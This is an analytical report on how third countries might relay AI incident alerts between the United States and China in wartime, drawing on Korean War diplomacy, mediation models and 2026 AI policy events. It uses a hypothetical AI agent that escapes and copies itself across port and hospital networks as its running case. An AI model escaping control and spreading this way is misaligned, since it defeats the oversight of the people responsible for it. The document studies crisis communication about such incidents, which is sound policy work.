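British ministers have remained open to working with China on AI. Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited China in early 2026, and on June 2 Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper told her counterpart in Beijing that Britain was willing to expand cooperation on AI, according to CGTN (2026). She also said that British policy on Taiwan had not changed since the two countries established diplomatic relations. In a speech in Doha on December 5, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for cooperation with Beijing on AI crisis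 hotlines. She did not announce an agreement, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). Chinese officials may find it odd that the proposal came from a spy chief, although intelligence services are used to talking to adversaries in private.

### The Network

The institutes of ten governments belong to the Network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the name with a reference to measurement, evaluation and science. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, and the American institute had become CAISI in June. The Network's new name describes what the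 members mostly do together and suits an American administration that dislikes talk of AI safety, but it also makes the Network sound less like a body that would handle an emergency.

The members have run several joint tests. In July 2025 they published the results of an exercise on AI agents, in which Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain led on cybersecurity. These exercises are meant to find out why testers in different countries get different results from the same model, which can happen because of small differences in setup. In July 2026 the Network published a document on best practice. This work would help in a crisis because a symptom list is only useful if a tester in another country, following the same instructions, finds the same symptoms.

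China is not a member of the Network. Its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts presented around the Paris summit in February 2025, links existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. The Association has mainly represented China in discussions with foreign experts, and does not appear to have a mandate to test companies' models before release. Its known contact with members of the Network consists mostly of conferences, such as the Singapore meeting of April 2025, which Tsinghua researchers attended. There is no public sign that the Association and the Network have tested a model together.

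China has also invited others to join its testing projects. According to Tanner and colleagues, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, called on organizations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarks at a UN-backed AI summit in Geneva in July 2026. If nothing connects the two efforts, engineers on each side may describe the same behavior in different terms, much as Japanese officials in 1945 argued over two translations of one English phrase.

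Singapore could look for the agent on its own networks. It has also run joint tests with the British, so it could repeat a British analysis and send Beijing the result under its own name.

### American messages through Peking

Britain has carried American messages to China before, including after fighting China in Korea. London recognized the People's Republic in January 1950, when Washington refused to. British troops fought Chinese forces from late that year until the armistice of July 1953, but British diplomats stayed in Beijing throughout.

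The only wartime example in the American diplomatic record cited here is discouraging. On November 22, 1950, as American-led forces advanced toward the Chinese border, the British envoy in Peking, John Hutchison, delivered a note to Vice Foreign Minister Zhang Hanfu. Hutchison stressed that the UN forces would respect the frontier and wanted a peaceful settlement. He then suggested a demilitarized zone in North Korea as his "personal view," and when Zhang asked whether he was speaking officially, he repeated that he was not. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Holmes) to the Secretary of State* relays Hutchison's report to London that Zhang "was not taken in" by the pretense that the idea was his own. China launched a huge attack three days later. Its forces had already crossed into Korea in October, so the message was probably too late.

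The British had more success after the armistice. In May 1954 Humphrey Trevelyan, the British chargé d'affaires, offered to act as an intermediary over Americans held in China because he was responsible for American interests there. According to *The Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the Department of State*, he would not ask Peking to let Americans go where they wished unless Washington would, in principle, let Chinese people detained in the United States do the same. A British go-between might likewise refuse to ask Beijing for the logs of a Chinese accident unless Washington was willing to hand over its own.

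Trevelyan was not neutral, though. He told the Americans that a Chinese official, Huan Xiang, had admitted China was holding American airmen, and asked them not to publicize it because the Chinese would immediately know he was the source. Chinese engineers who sent questions about the runaway agent through London would reveal which of their systems it had reached, and would have to expect the British to tell Washington.

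In July 1954 Trevelyan delivered two American protests to Zhang, one about the shooting down of a Cathay Pacific airliner near Hainan and the other about an attack on US Navy planes in the area afterwards. According to McConaughy's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, Zhang rejected both. Later that day the Chinese ministry handed the papers back to a member of Trevelyan's staff, saying that Trevelyan had forgotten to take them. The ministry returned a third American protest in August.

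The airliner was British, and Zhang maintained that the incident concerned only the British and Chinese governments. London submitted its own claim for £367,000 in September, and Peking accepted the figure in October. Britain then planned to invite Americans to submit their claims through London.

The British also helped to arrange the ambassadorial talks that opened in Geneva on August 1, 1955. Their chargé d'affaires, Con O'Neill, took Premier Zhou Enlai a proposed announcement that credited the agreement to communication "through the diplomatic channels of the United Kingdom," according to *Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai and British Charge d'Affaires Con O'Neill*. *Sino-U.S. Ambassadorial Talks*, by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, still credits British and Indian mediation.

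China therefore accepted a US ally as a messenger, but mainly after the shooting had stopped and on matters it wanted to discuss. The British diplomats carried messages about prisoners and meeting dates, which needed no technical explanation and raised no doubt about whether the British had checked the facts.

### Would Beijing treat a British warning as American?

In 1954 Peking treated Britain's own requests very differently from those it made on Washington's behalf, even when the same diplomat delivered both. This suggests how London might word an AI warning. If the agent had also reached British hospitals or ports, the institute could describe its own findings there and ask Chinese engineers whether they were seeing the same thing. Beijing could answer that message without dealing with the United States. If London forwarded an American text under a British cover note, it would repeat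 Hutchison's mistake.

The line would be harder to draw now. Britain learned about the airliner on its own, but its knowledge of American models comes from American companies, on terms that Washington sets. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two countries also announced an AI defense partnership in September 2026. At the Paris summit of February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration that China signed, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Britain also shares its findings with other allies. In October 2026 it renewed a partnership with Canada that covers coordinated testing and information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

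British policy sometimes differs from American policy. The week he announced the defense partnership, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for the G20 countries to agree on global AI rules, which Trump opposes. Chinese officials would notice such differences, and they made good use of them in the 1950s. But a disagreement about regulation is weak evidence of what Britain would do in a war, which its military commitments in Asia might draw it into.

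Beijing would probably treat a British technical message as an American one that competent people had checked. That could be enough for an incident alert, because Chinese engineers could search their own networks for the symptoms regardless of who reported them. It would not be enough for a reassurance about American intent, because the British would be vouching for an ally whose secrets they could not fully see.

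### The Paris Call

The newest promise to share alerts came from a meeting French President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on November 9, 2026. The signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security recognized the value of sharing "timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents" among companies and governments. They also said that rapid alert systems were essential and that the Network could help make test results comparable (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)).

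Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first states to sign the Paris declaration. The list of signatories published the next day in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and includes companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

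The commitment is loose because the text does not define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name an office to receive reports. The signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" but did not commit to creating one.

American companies have nevertheless endorsed sharing incident information with foreign governments, though their own government has not. In the opening case, the company could cite the Paris Call as a reason to alert London or Paris at the same time as Washington. Anthropic's conduct in September suggests that the company would be unlikely to do so if the US government told it not to. If the alert did reach France or Britain, either could pass it to Beijing, provided its embassy there was still open.

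Seven of the nine states are treaty allies of the United States, and Bahrain has long hosted an American naval headquarters. Sierra Leone is the only one that Beijing would not associate with the American military, and it has no body that tests frontier models. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) remains open to new endorsements, so China could still sign. If it did so before a war, London and Paris could send it an alert as a fellow signatory, under their own commitment and without needing a request from Washington.

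## Would a warning passed on by a third party be believed?

In October 1950, an Indian diplomat relayed to the United States a Chinese threat to enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. The warning reached Washington within about a day, nearly a week before the troops crossed. This is the closest precedent for a wartime AI warning between the two countries, because neither had an embassy in the other's capital, their armies were about to fight, and a third country carried the message.

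### Zhou's message to Panikkar

By the end of September 1950, American-led UN forces had driven the North Korean army back to the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. Late on October 2, Chinese Premier Zhou Enlai called in India's ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. According to the Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou said that if American troops crossed the line, China could not sit idly by. He added *women yao guan*, which can mean anything from "we will concern ourselves with it" to "we will step in," and asked Panikkar to tell Prime Minister Nehru. Panikkar pointed out that the Americans might cross within 12 hours, while Delhi would need 18 to do anything useful. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

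Panikkar also gave the message to the British envoy in Peking, and the American embassy in London cabled it to the State Department on October 3. Two days later the acting secretary of state, James Webb (1950), sent a circular, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, asking American embassies what they knew about Chinese intentions. In Webb's version, China would send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. In the published Chinese transcript, Zhou does not mention sending troops and makes no exception for South Koreans. The transcript comes from an edited collection of his papers, so the editors may have cut something. Or Panikkar may have correctly understood a hint from Zhou and stated it plainly.

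South Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel on October 1, 1950, and the US 1st Cavalry Division followed on October 9. Chinese troops began entering North Korea in the middle of the month. The US Army's official history, reproduced in Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, estimates that about 80,000 had crossed the border by November 1. China's main offensive, on November 25, forced the UN armies into a massive retreat.

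### Why Washington went ahead

American officials doubted the warning partly because it came from Panikkar. They thought he had "distinct Communist leanings and anti-American feelings," according to Korean War Online's *The Invasion of North Korea*, another chapter of the Army history. He had also reported on September 25 that China itself would not intervene, as Thompson recounts in *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War*. Panikkar explained that Chinese rhetoric had changed drastically after UN forces took Seoul two days later. Both reports may have been accurate when he sent them, but the change made him look unreliable in Washington.

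Officials also discounted the warning when it came from people they had no reason to dislike. In late September the Dutch chargé in Peking reported that Chinese leaders were considering armed intervention if American forces crossed the 38th parallel. Alan Kirk (1950), the American ambassador in Moscow, weighed the Dutch and Indian reports together in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* and found both difficult to accept. He reasoned that the logical time for China to intervene had been the summer, when UN forces were desperately defending a small corner of Korea, and that Peking was probably bluffing. He did not object to the sources, and he still advised prudence.

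Most senior officials shared his reasoning. Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, found the same argument about timing in a CIA assessment of October 12. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, repeated it to President Truman on October 15. Many officials also believed that Moscow controlled Chinese policy, and Moscow was visibly holding back. Truman suspected the warning was blackmail, because a UN committee was due to hold a key vote on Korea on October 4. Some people assumed that a government that meant to attack would not announce it. Anyone who assumes this will disbelieve every warning, because they will take the sending of it as evidence that it is false.

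Zhou's warning also came five days after Truman had authorized MacArthur, on September 27, to cross the parallel. U. Alexis Johnson, a State Department official who thought Zhou was probably bluffing but perhaps not entirely, proposed leaving the fighting north of the line to South Korean troops. That would have met Zhou's condition, at least as Webb reported it. The department's China office wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff." The Joint Chiefs of Staff responded within the existing plan, telling MacArthur on October 9 to keep fighting if the Chinese came in, provided that he had a reasonable chance of success. Ovodenko finds that the warnings made officials more worried without changing the policy.

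The suspicion of a bluff and the plans already under way probably did more than Panikkar's reputation to make officials dismiss the warning. They also discounted Zhou's public statement on September 30 that China would not tolerate the invasion of its neighbor, which they could hear without a go-between. Distrust of Panikkar gave them one more reason to believe what they already thought. This is a judgment about what would have happened with a better messenger, and archives can't settle it.

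No messenger could have offered certainty either, because Chinese leaders were still debating intervention in early October. By October 7 they were much closer to intervening. In *Telegram from Zhou Enlai to Ni Zhiliang*, sent that day, Zhou (1950) told his ambassador in North Korea that the party's leaders had discussed all questions about battle operations with a North Korean envoy.

Repeated public reassurances that the United States had no designs on China also failed to convince Peking. Ovodenko thinks American military actions outweighed them, since the US Navy had moved into the Taiwan Strait and American aircraft had struck places in Manchuria. By Panikkar's account, British foreign secretary Ernest Bevin asked him to give Zhou a friendly message with vague assurances on October 9, the day the 1st Cavalry crossed the 38th parallel. Chinese officials who read an American note about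 an escaped AI agent would likewise compare it with what American forces were doing that week.

Zhou gained some credibility from having been right once. In February 1951, when he sent another warning through the Indians, British officials mostly took it for propaganda meant to divide India from the United States. But Penfield (1951), at the American embassy in London, noticed an "underlying uneasiness" that Zhou might again mean what he said.

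### Why a peacemaker is hard to believe

The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2003) argues that a go-between that favors one side can be more believable than a neutral one. Many people would expect the reverse, because a neutral go-between has no reason to favor either side. Kydd set out the full model in a 2002 working paper, *Which Side Are You On?*

In Kydd's game, one state holds something that another wants and has to decide how much to give up without knowing whether its opponent would fight. A mediator can pass on information about this, which is sometimes wrong. In Kydd's example, the first state starts out thinking the odds are even, and the mediator's information is wrong 40% of the time. If the state believes the mediator, a message that the opponent is unlikely to fight raises its estimate of the chance that the opponent won't fight from 50% to 60%, and it gives up less. A message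 that the opponent will probably fight lowers that estimate to 40%, and the state gives up more.

A mediator that cares only about avoiding war will tell a state that its opponent will fight, whatever the mediator knows, because the warning always makes war less likely by leading the state to concede more. A state that understands this will ignore the warning. A mediator that partly shares the state's interests would rather see it keep what it has if the opponent is weak, so its advice to give way is informative. But if the mediator badly wants the state to win, its encouragement isn't credible, because it will urge the state on even when the danger is real.

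Kydd illustrates this with two attempts at mediation. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to convince Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig's envoy told General Galtieri this in Spanish, and Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In June 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to accept a deal over Kosovo, partly by telling him to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Russia was sympathetic to Serbia, so it had no reason to exaggerate the threat. The cases also differ in that NATO had been bombing Serbia for more than two months by June 1999, so Milosevic could see for himself what it was willing to do.

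A reassurance about AI is advice to hold back, so Kydd's argument applies to it almost unchanged. If Washington said that its AI agent had escaped by accident, and a state that wanted only peace vouched for this to Beijing, Chinese officials could reply that such a state would do so whether or not it was true. They would have more reason to believe a country that would willingly have told them if the Americans were lying. Pakistan, which mediated between the United States and Iran in 2026, is much closer to Beijing than Switzerland is. Russia is close too, but the argument also requires that the go-between lose something if the war grows, and Russia might not.

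Washington would have to accept a go-between that could side against it. Kydd writes that NATO sought a mediator biased against it because only such a mediator could convince Milosevic. He adds that a state may also accept one because refusing would suggest it had something to hide. This reason holds only if other countries interpret a refusal that way, and during a war they might attribute it to the need for secrecy.

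Kydd acknowledges that a neutral go-between might tell the truth to protect its reputation, but in his setting its claims are hard to check, because a state that gives way never learns whether its opponent would have fought. This is less of a problem with AI accidents, because investigators can compare logs and code months later. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues build on Kydd's model and argue that democratic mediators have more to lose by lying, since their own press is more likely to expose them. A Swiss or Singaporean go-between working in strict secrecy would gain less credibility this way.

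Kydd also thinks an unbiased expert could truthfully inform both sides when they are unsure about the same fact and neither is concealing it. This partly applies to how a runaway agent spreads, but not to whether someone released it deliberately, because one side knows the answer.

### A messenger that knows only what the two sides tell it

Kydd assumes that his mediator has information of its own and does not ask where it comes from. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, consider a go-between that knows only what the two sides have told it. They prove that any result the two states can reach through it is one they could also reach by talking directly.

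A simple example of theirs shows why. Country 1 makes a demand, and Country 2 accepts it or fights. War would cost Country 2 either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chances, and only Country 2 knows which. Country 1 does best by making a large demand that Country 2 will accept only if its cost is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of war. A go-between might offer to find out the true cost. But if it will pass the answer on, a Country 2 with the higher cost has the same reason to claim the lower one as it would when talking to Country 1 directly. If the go-between will not pass the answer on, or Country 1 would not believe it, Country 2 can safely tell the truth, but doing so does nothing to prevent war.

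The proof assumes that either state is always free to choose war and that each is unsure about the other's costs. The authors acknowledge that models in which the states are instead unsure who would win give different results. They also compare the go-between with direct conversation, which may not exist once the embassies have closed and the incident channel has failed. A Swiss ambassador would then still be useful for delivering a sealed note, but by this argument the note would be no more believable than a phone call from Washington.

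Their example of an informed go-between is Robert Gates, whom the United States sent to India and Pakistan during a crisis in 1990. Gates brought American intelligence and the results of war games, and told both governments that neither would gain from a war. In Alastair Smith and Allan Stam's 2003 model, the mediator also has an outside source of information, and the belligerents disagree about something that affects them both, such as who is more likely to win.

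Fey and Ramsay report a 2008 study in which Burcu Savun scored mediators on their likely knowledge of the belligerents, based on embassies, trade and alliances. Mediators that scored zero had a predicted 1.4% chance of success, compared with 6% for a low score, 18% for a medium one and 40% for a high one. The measure cannot separate knowledge from influence, because a country with these ties can also offer rewards and make threats. Fey and Ramsay's own analysis of 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984 found that mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

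In a laboratory experiment, 212 students at the University of Maryland played out a border crisis between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board did not improve the players' results compared with having no mediator, and may have made them worse. Mediators who could offer rewards and punishments did improve the results. This is weak evidence about governments at war, because the players were students at computers. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, argue from civil wars that diplomats who know the fighters well are harder to mislead.

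A more recent model is more favorable to go-betweens. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) show that a mediator who moves back and forth between the parties can always bring them to an efficient settlement, which a single round of mediation cannot guarantee. The mediator helps each party gradually work out how much it values a settlement. That takes repeated meetings, so the model fits peace talks better than an alert about an agent that copies itself every few minutes.

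### How reliable a go-between would have to be

Some arithmetic shows how much a go-between's checking is worth. Suppose Washington warns Beijing that the runaway agent has entered Chinese port software, and that the only remedy is to take the ports offline. Chinese officials suspect a trick to close their ports during a war. They think a warning like this has a 0.2 chance of being true. It comes through a go-between that passes on every true warning and lets through false ones with probability *q*. Out of 100 such warnings, 20 would be true and all 20 would arrive, along with 80*q* false ones. When one arrives, the officials should therefore believe it with probability

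0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*).

Taking the ports offline causes a loss of 30 units and prevents a loss of 100 if the warning is true. Acting is worthwhile once the officials think the warning has at least a 0.3 probability of being true, which requires *q* to be no higher than about 0.58.

| Chance that a false warning gets through (*q*) | Belief after the warning arrives | Expected loss averted | Worth a cost of 30? |
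|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 33 | Just |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 25 | No |
| 1 | 0.2 | 20 | No |

A go-between that stops fewer than about four in ten false warnings is no more useful than one that stops none, because the officials will ignore whatever it sends. Above that level, better checking helps a great deal. Averaged over all the warnings Washington might send, Beijing gains 2 units per warning when the go-between stops half of the false ones (*q* = 0.5) and 14 when it stops them all (*q* = 0).

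A messenger's honesty has little to do with its *q*. A messenger that forwards every message unaltered has a *q* of 1. By custom a protecting power does this, so its delivery of a note shows that the note came from Washington, but not whether it is true.

The same formula separates three problems in 1950. Officials suspected a bluff, so they started from a low probability. Panikkar's reputation made them treat his *q* as close to 1, and he could not have checked Zhou's intentions anyway. Plans already under way gave them more to lose by acting. These problems compound one another. If Chinese officials began with a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.2, as they easily might after weeks of fighting, *q* would have to be about 0.12 or less.

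#### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real go-betweens also stop some true warnings, and strict ones stop more. The effect on Beijing's belief depends on how many times more likely a true warning is to get through than a false one. A go-between that passed half the true warnings and a quarter of the false ones would leave Beijing's belief at one third, and so would one that passed all the true warnings and half the false ones. But with the first, Beijing would miss half of the real emergencies.

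The agent also keeps spreading during any check. If a day of tests cut the loss that Beijing could still avert from 100 to 50, its officials would need to be at least 60% sure the warning was true before acting, and *q* would have to fall to about 0.17. A slow check is therefore worth waiting for only if it is much better than a quick one.

The starting probability would not stay fixed either. If Beijing began closing ports whenever a warning arrived, American commanders would have a reason to send false ones, and Chinese officials would lower their estimate. They would also have to guess *q*, probably having seen the go-between handle at most one or two such warnings.

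The largest omission is that Chinese engineers could check for the agent themselves. Suppose that, before deciding whether to close the ports, they could search a few port computers for the agent's files, at a loss of 1 unit. If they found the agent, they would still have to close the ports, which would leave them 70 units better off. Searching is therefore better than ignoring the warning if they think it has more than about a 1.4% chance of being true, so even a warning that nobody had checked would justify a search. This means an incident alert can work even if the receiver distrusts the messenger, provided that Washington writes it so that the receiver can test it easily and without trusting anything in it. Zhou's warning could not be tested this way, because American intelligence could count divisions in Manchuria but could not verify China's intentions.

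A reassurance is hard to test, so Beijing would have to rely mostly on the go-between's judgment. The go-between's neutrality seems to matter less than whether it can check the American account for itself and whether Beijing believes it would say so if the account were false. This is an inference from models and a few cases, none of which involved software.

### Two go-betweens in a chain

Kydd suspects that good mediators are rare because the closer a country is to one state, the less it tends to know about that state's opponent. AI makes this worse, because the British testers who can run American models work for an American ally, and the governments that Beijing trusts most have the least access to American laboratories.

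Two go-betweens might divide the work, with Britain examining the logs and the model, and Pakistan questioning Britain's findings and deciding whether to support them in Beijing. Suppose that Britain stopped half of all false American warnings, and that Pakistan independently stopped half of the rest. A quarter of the false warnings would then reach Beijing, and its belief in any warning it received would be 0.5, compared with one third if either country worked alone. Even if each country also stopped a tenth of the true warnings it received, Beijing's belief would be about 0.45.

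Those figures hold only if the two go-betweens judge the warning independently. If Pakistani officials simply trusted the British, Pakistan would stop nothing that Britain had let through, and belief would fall back to one third or lower. Kydd's argument also applies between Britain and Pakistan. Britain would want Beijing to accept the American account, so its opinion alone should not do much to convince Islamabad.

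There is some evidence that go-betweens do better when they have ties to both sides. *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of international organizations that mediated in civil wars between 1975 and 2004, found that those whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members had no stake. This may not hold in a US–China war, because the study covers single organizations, which can settle their disagreements internally, and civil wars, in which outside governments often have much more influence than anyone would have over Washington or Beijing.

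The historical cases are less encouraging. Zhou's warning of October 1950 passed through India, which was on speaking terms with Peking, and then through Britain, Washington's main ally in the war. In late September the British Foreign Office had already told the State Department that China might intervene because it saw a threat to its regime, though the Foreign Office thought intervention was not in Peking's interest. The US went ahead anyway, so even a trusted second messenger could not overcome Washington's plans and its belief that China was bluffing.

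The same route was working again two years later, as Chester Bowles, the American ambassador in Delhi, describes in *The Ambassador in India (Bowles) to the Department of State* (1952). Zhou spoke to the Indian ambassador in Peking on October 31, 1952, the Indian foreign ministry informed the British, and a British diplomat told Bowles about a week later. Delegations could wait a week for news about an armistice, but that would be too long for port engineers.

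Spoken messages also lose precision each time they are passed on. Earlier in 1952 Walter Gifford, the American ambassador in London, reported that Zhou's proposals to Panikkar had not been written down until a recent Chinese note, and that the British now thought they would have to ask India for clarification.

Belligerents can also use two messengers at once. In January 1951 Hutchison, the British envoy, met China's deputy foreign minister, and Panikkar met Zhou separately. The CIA (1951) noted that both envoys came away thinking China was still prepared to consider a settlement. Their agreement made it unlikely that either had misheard, but it did not show that China was sincere, since officials of the same ministry would also have given consistent accounts if they were bluffing.

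Two AI messengers would have the same weakness if both relied on the American company's account. Singapore could avoid it by finding the agent on its own networks. A country closer to Beijing could avoid it if British testers gave its engineers test files to run. If the warning went from London to Islamabad, the test files would have to go with it, because Beijing would trust little of what Pakistan said beyond what Pakistani engineers had been able to see for themselves.

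## Can AI risk information be passed on without helping the enemy?

If the United States gave Pakistani engineers test files to check an American warning, they could also use the files to study an American AI agent, and they could give copies to Beijing. More detail makes a warning easier to check but also reveals more to the enemy. How serious this problem is depends on the kind of information.

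### What each kind gives away

The table lists the five kinds of AI risk information, starting with the one that gives away the least. The order is based on reasoning, because no countries at war are known to have exchanged such information.

| Kind | What it reveals about the sender | What the enemy could do with it | Value if it arrives late | Can the receiver check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance about intent | That it fears retaliation | Demand something for holding back | None once retaliation has begun | Hardly |
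| Incident alert | That it had an accident | Clean its networks, or capture the agent | Falls by the hour | Yes, by searching its own machines |
| Safety methods | How it controls its AI | Make its own models safer, and perhaps more useful | Lasts for years | Yes, by trying them |
| Test results | What its AI can and cannot do | Plan around those limits | Lasts until the next model | Only with access to the model |
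| Vulnerability details | A flaw in its own systems, if it uses the same software | Fix the flaw, or attack through it | Falls for defenders, lasts for attackers | Yes, by trying the flaw |

The drawback of a reassurance is diplomatic. An incident alert reveals little if it describes only the traces an AI agent leaves behind. But an agent may rename its files or move to new network addresses, and engineers who search for the old traces and find none may wrongly conclude that their machines are clean.

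Chinese engineers who received an American method for keeping agents inside a test environment could check for themselves years later whether it worked. Some methods are more sensitive. Even in peacetime talks, Singer would not let either side explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge it feeds into models in fields such as biology. The US government would consult the AI companies to avoid giving anything away by accident.

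Test results are a poor choice of information to share in a war. If Washington reported how often a model completed a simulated network attack, Chinese commanders would learn roughly how good their defenses had to be. Yet they might not believe the figure, because they could not check it without the model.

Vulnerability details are the most dangerous information to pass on. For example, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling the company. It warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen its tool, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. The thieves published the tool in April. In May, the WannaCry attack, which the US and British governments later blamed on North Korea, used it to lock computers around the world that lacked the fix, including some in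 British hospitals.

American companies already do not share this kind of information with China. In April 2026 Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which lets selected organizations use its Mythos model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. By July the project included 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to Brookings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

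### Sharing with a rival and sharing with an enemy

In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of technical AI safety would let geopolitical rivals cooperate without harming themselves. They looked for four risks. Joint work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, or expose other secrets, such as weak points in the power grid. It might also let the rival do harm directly, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software.

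The authors examined four areas of work against each of these risks, drawing on published research and earlier cooperation such as the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. They did not weigh the benefits of cooperation or claim that their lists of areas and risks were complete. All 22 authors worked at North American or European institutions, so a Chinese view of what counts as sensitive is missing.

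They judged verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not advise against cooperating on the other two. The last column of the table extends their argument to war, which they did not discuss.

| Area | What it covers | Between rivals | Between enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it | Easier | Visits to data centers would end, but narrow checks on files could continue |
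| Protocols | Written procedures and standards, including those for reporting incidents | Easier | Existing ones would still work, but new ones would be hard to negotiate |
| Infrastructure | Shared software and computing power for safety research | Harder | Neither side would run software the other could have altered |
| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how safe it is | Harder | Joint tests would end, and results on dangerous abilities would be military secrets |

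The relative importance of the four risks would also change. An enemy would need months to turn a better training method into a better weapon, but it could use a backdoor or a map of the power grid the same day. In a short war, the exposure of secrets and the openings for harm would matter more than the spread of capabilities.

The risk of helping the enemy would affect verification most. Bucknall and colleagues worried that inspectors in a data center might learn about its security systems and hardware weaknesses. In a war, that knowledge would help the enemy bomb the building or break into it. They proposed limiting each check to facts that everyone already knows, as the Open Skies Treaty did with its cameras. Engineers could do something similar during a war by comparing the hashes of two files, which shows whether the files match without revealing their contents.

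Protocols would hold up best because, according to the paper, writing one down mostly standardizes what both governments already know, so neither has to reveal a secret. The paper's list of possible subjects includes standards for AI incidents, such as a common definition and rules on what information goes to whom. An alert form is one such protocol, and the two governments would have to agree on it before a war.

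In an example close to the opening case, they suggest that a state could share a technique that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy itself without human approval, if sharing it lowered risk worldwide and revealed nothing sensitive. Information about a runaway agent would easily meet the first condition, but a wartime government would consider far more things sensitive.

### The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found

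On December 5, 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had to decide how to share a discovery that could be used to protect people or to harm them. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption designed to resist future quantum computers, and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

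The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Their statement did not name the affected algorithms.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened a digital signature scheme called HAWK, and the other worked against a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Anthropic noted that neither affected any production system. The company therefore seems to publish attacks unless they put someone's data at risk.

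*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the results.

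A government that feared such a theft in peacetime would hardly send the same mathematics to Beijing in a war. Chinese engineers could use it to work out which of their own systems to replace, and Chinese codebreakers to work out which American messages they might read. If the NSA could exploit the weakness against Chinese communications, even warning Beijing to change its encryption without sending the mathematics would mean giving up that advantage.

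Delay makes this kind of warning much less useful, because new encryption cannot protect messages that an enemy has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

#### A remedy without the flaw

American officials partly got around the problem by announcing the remedy without explaining the flaw. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It also told them to remove several older methods, including some that websites widely use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The advice was public, so Chinese officials could read it as soon as American companies could, without a go-between.

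After a briefing from the NSA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre then vouched for the discovery. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the centre added that the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use, other than the post-quantum ones in Anthropic's recent papers. Beijing might see a British confirmation of an American AI alert in much the same way, as an ally's assertion that the facts were right, without evidence that anyone could test.

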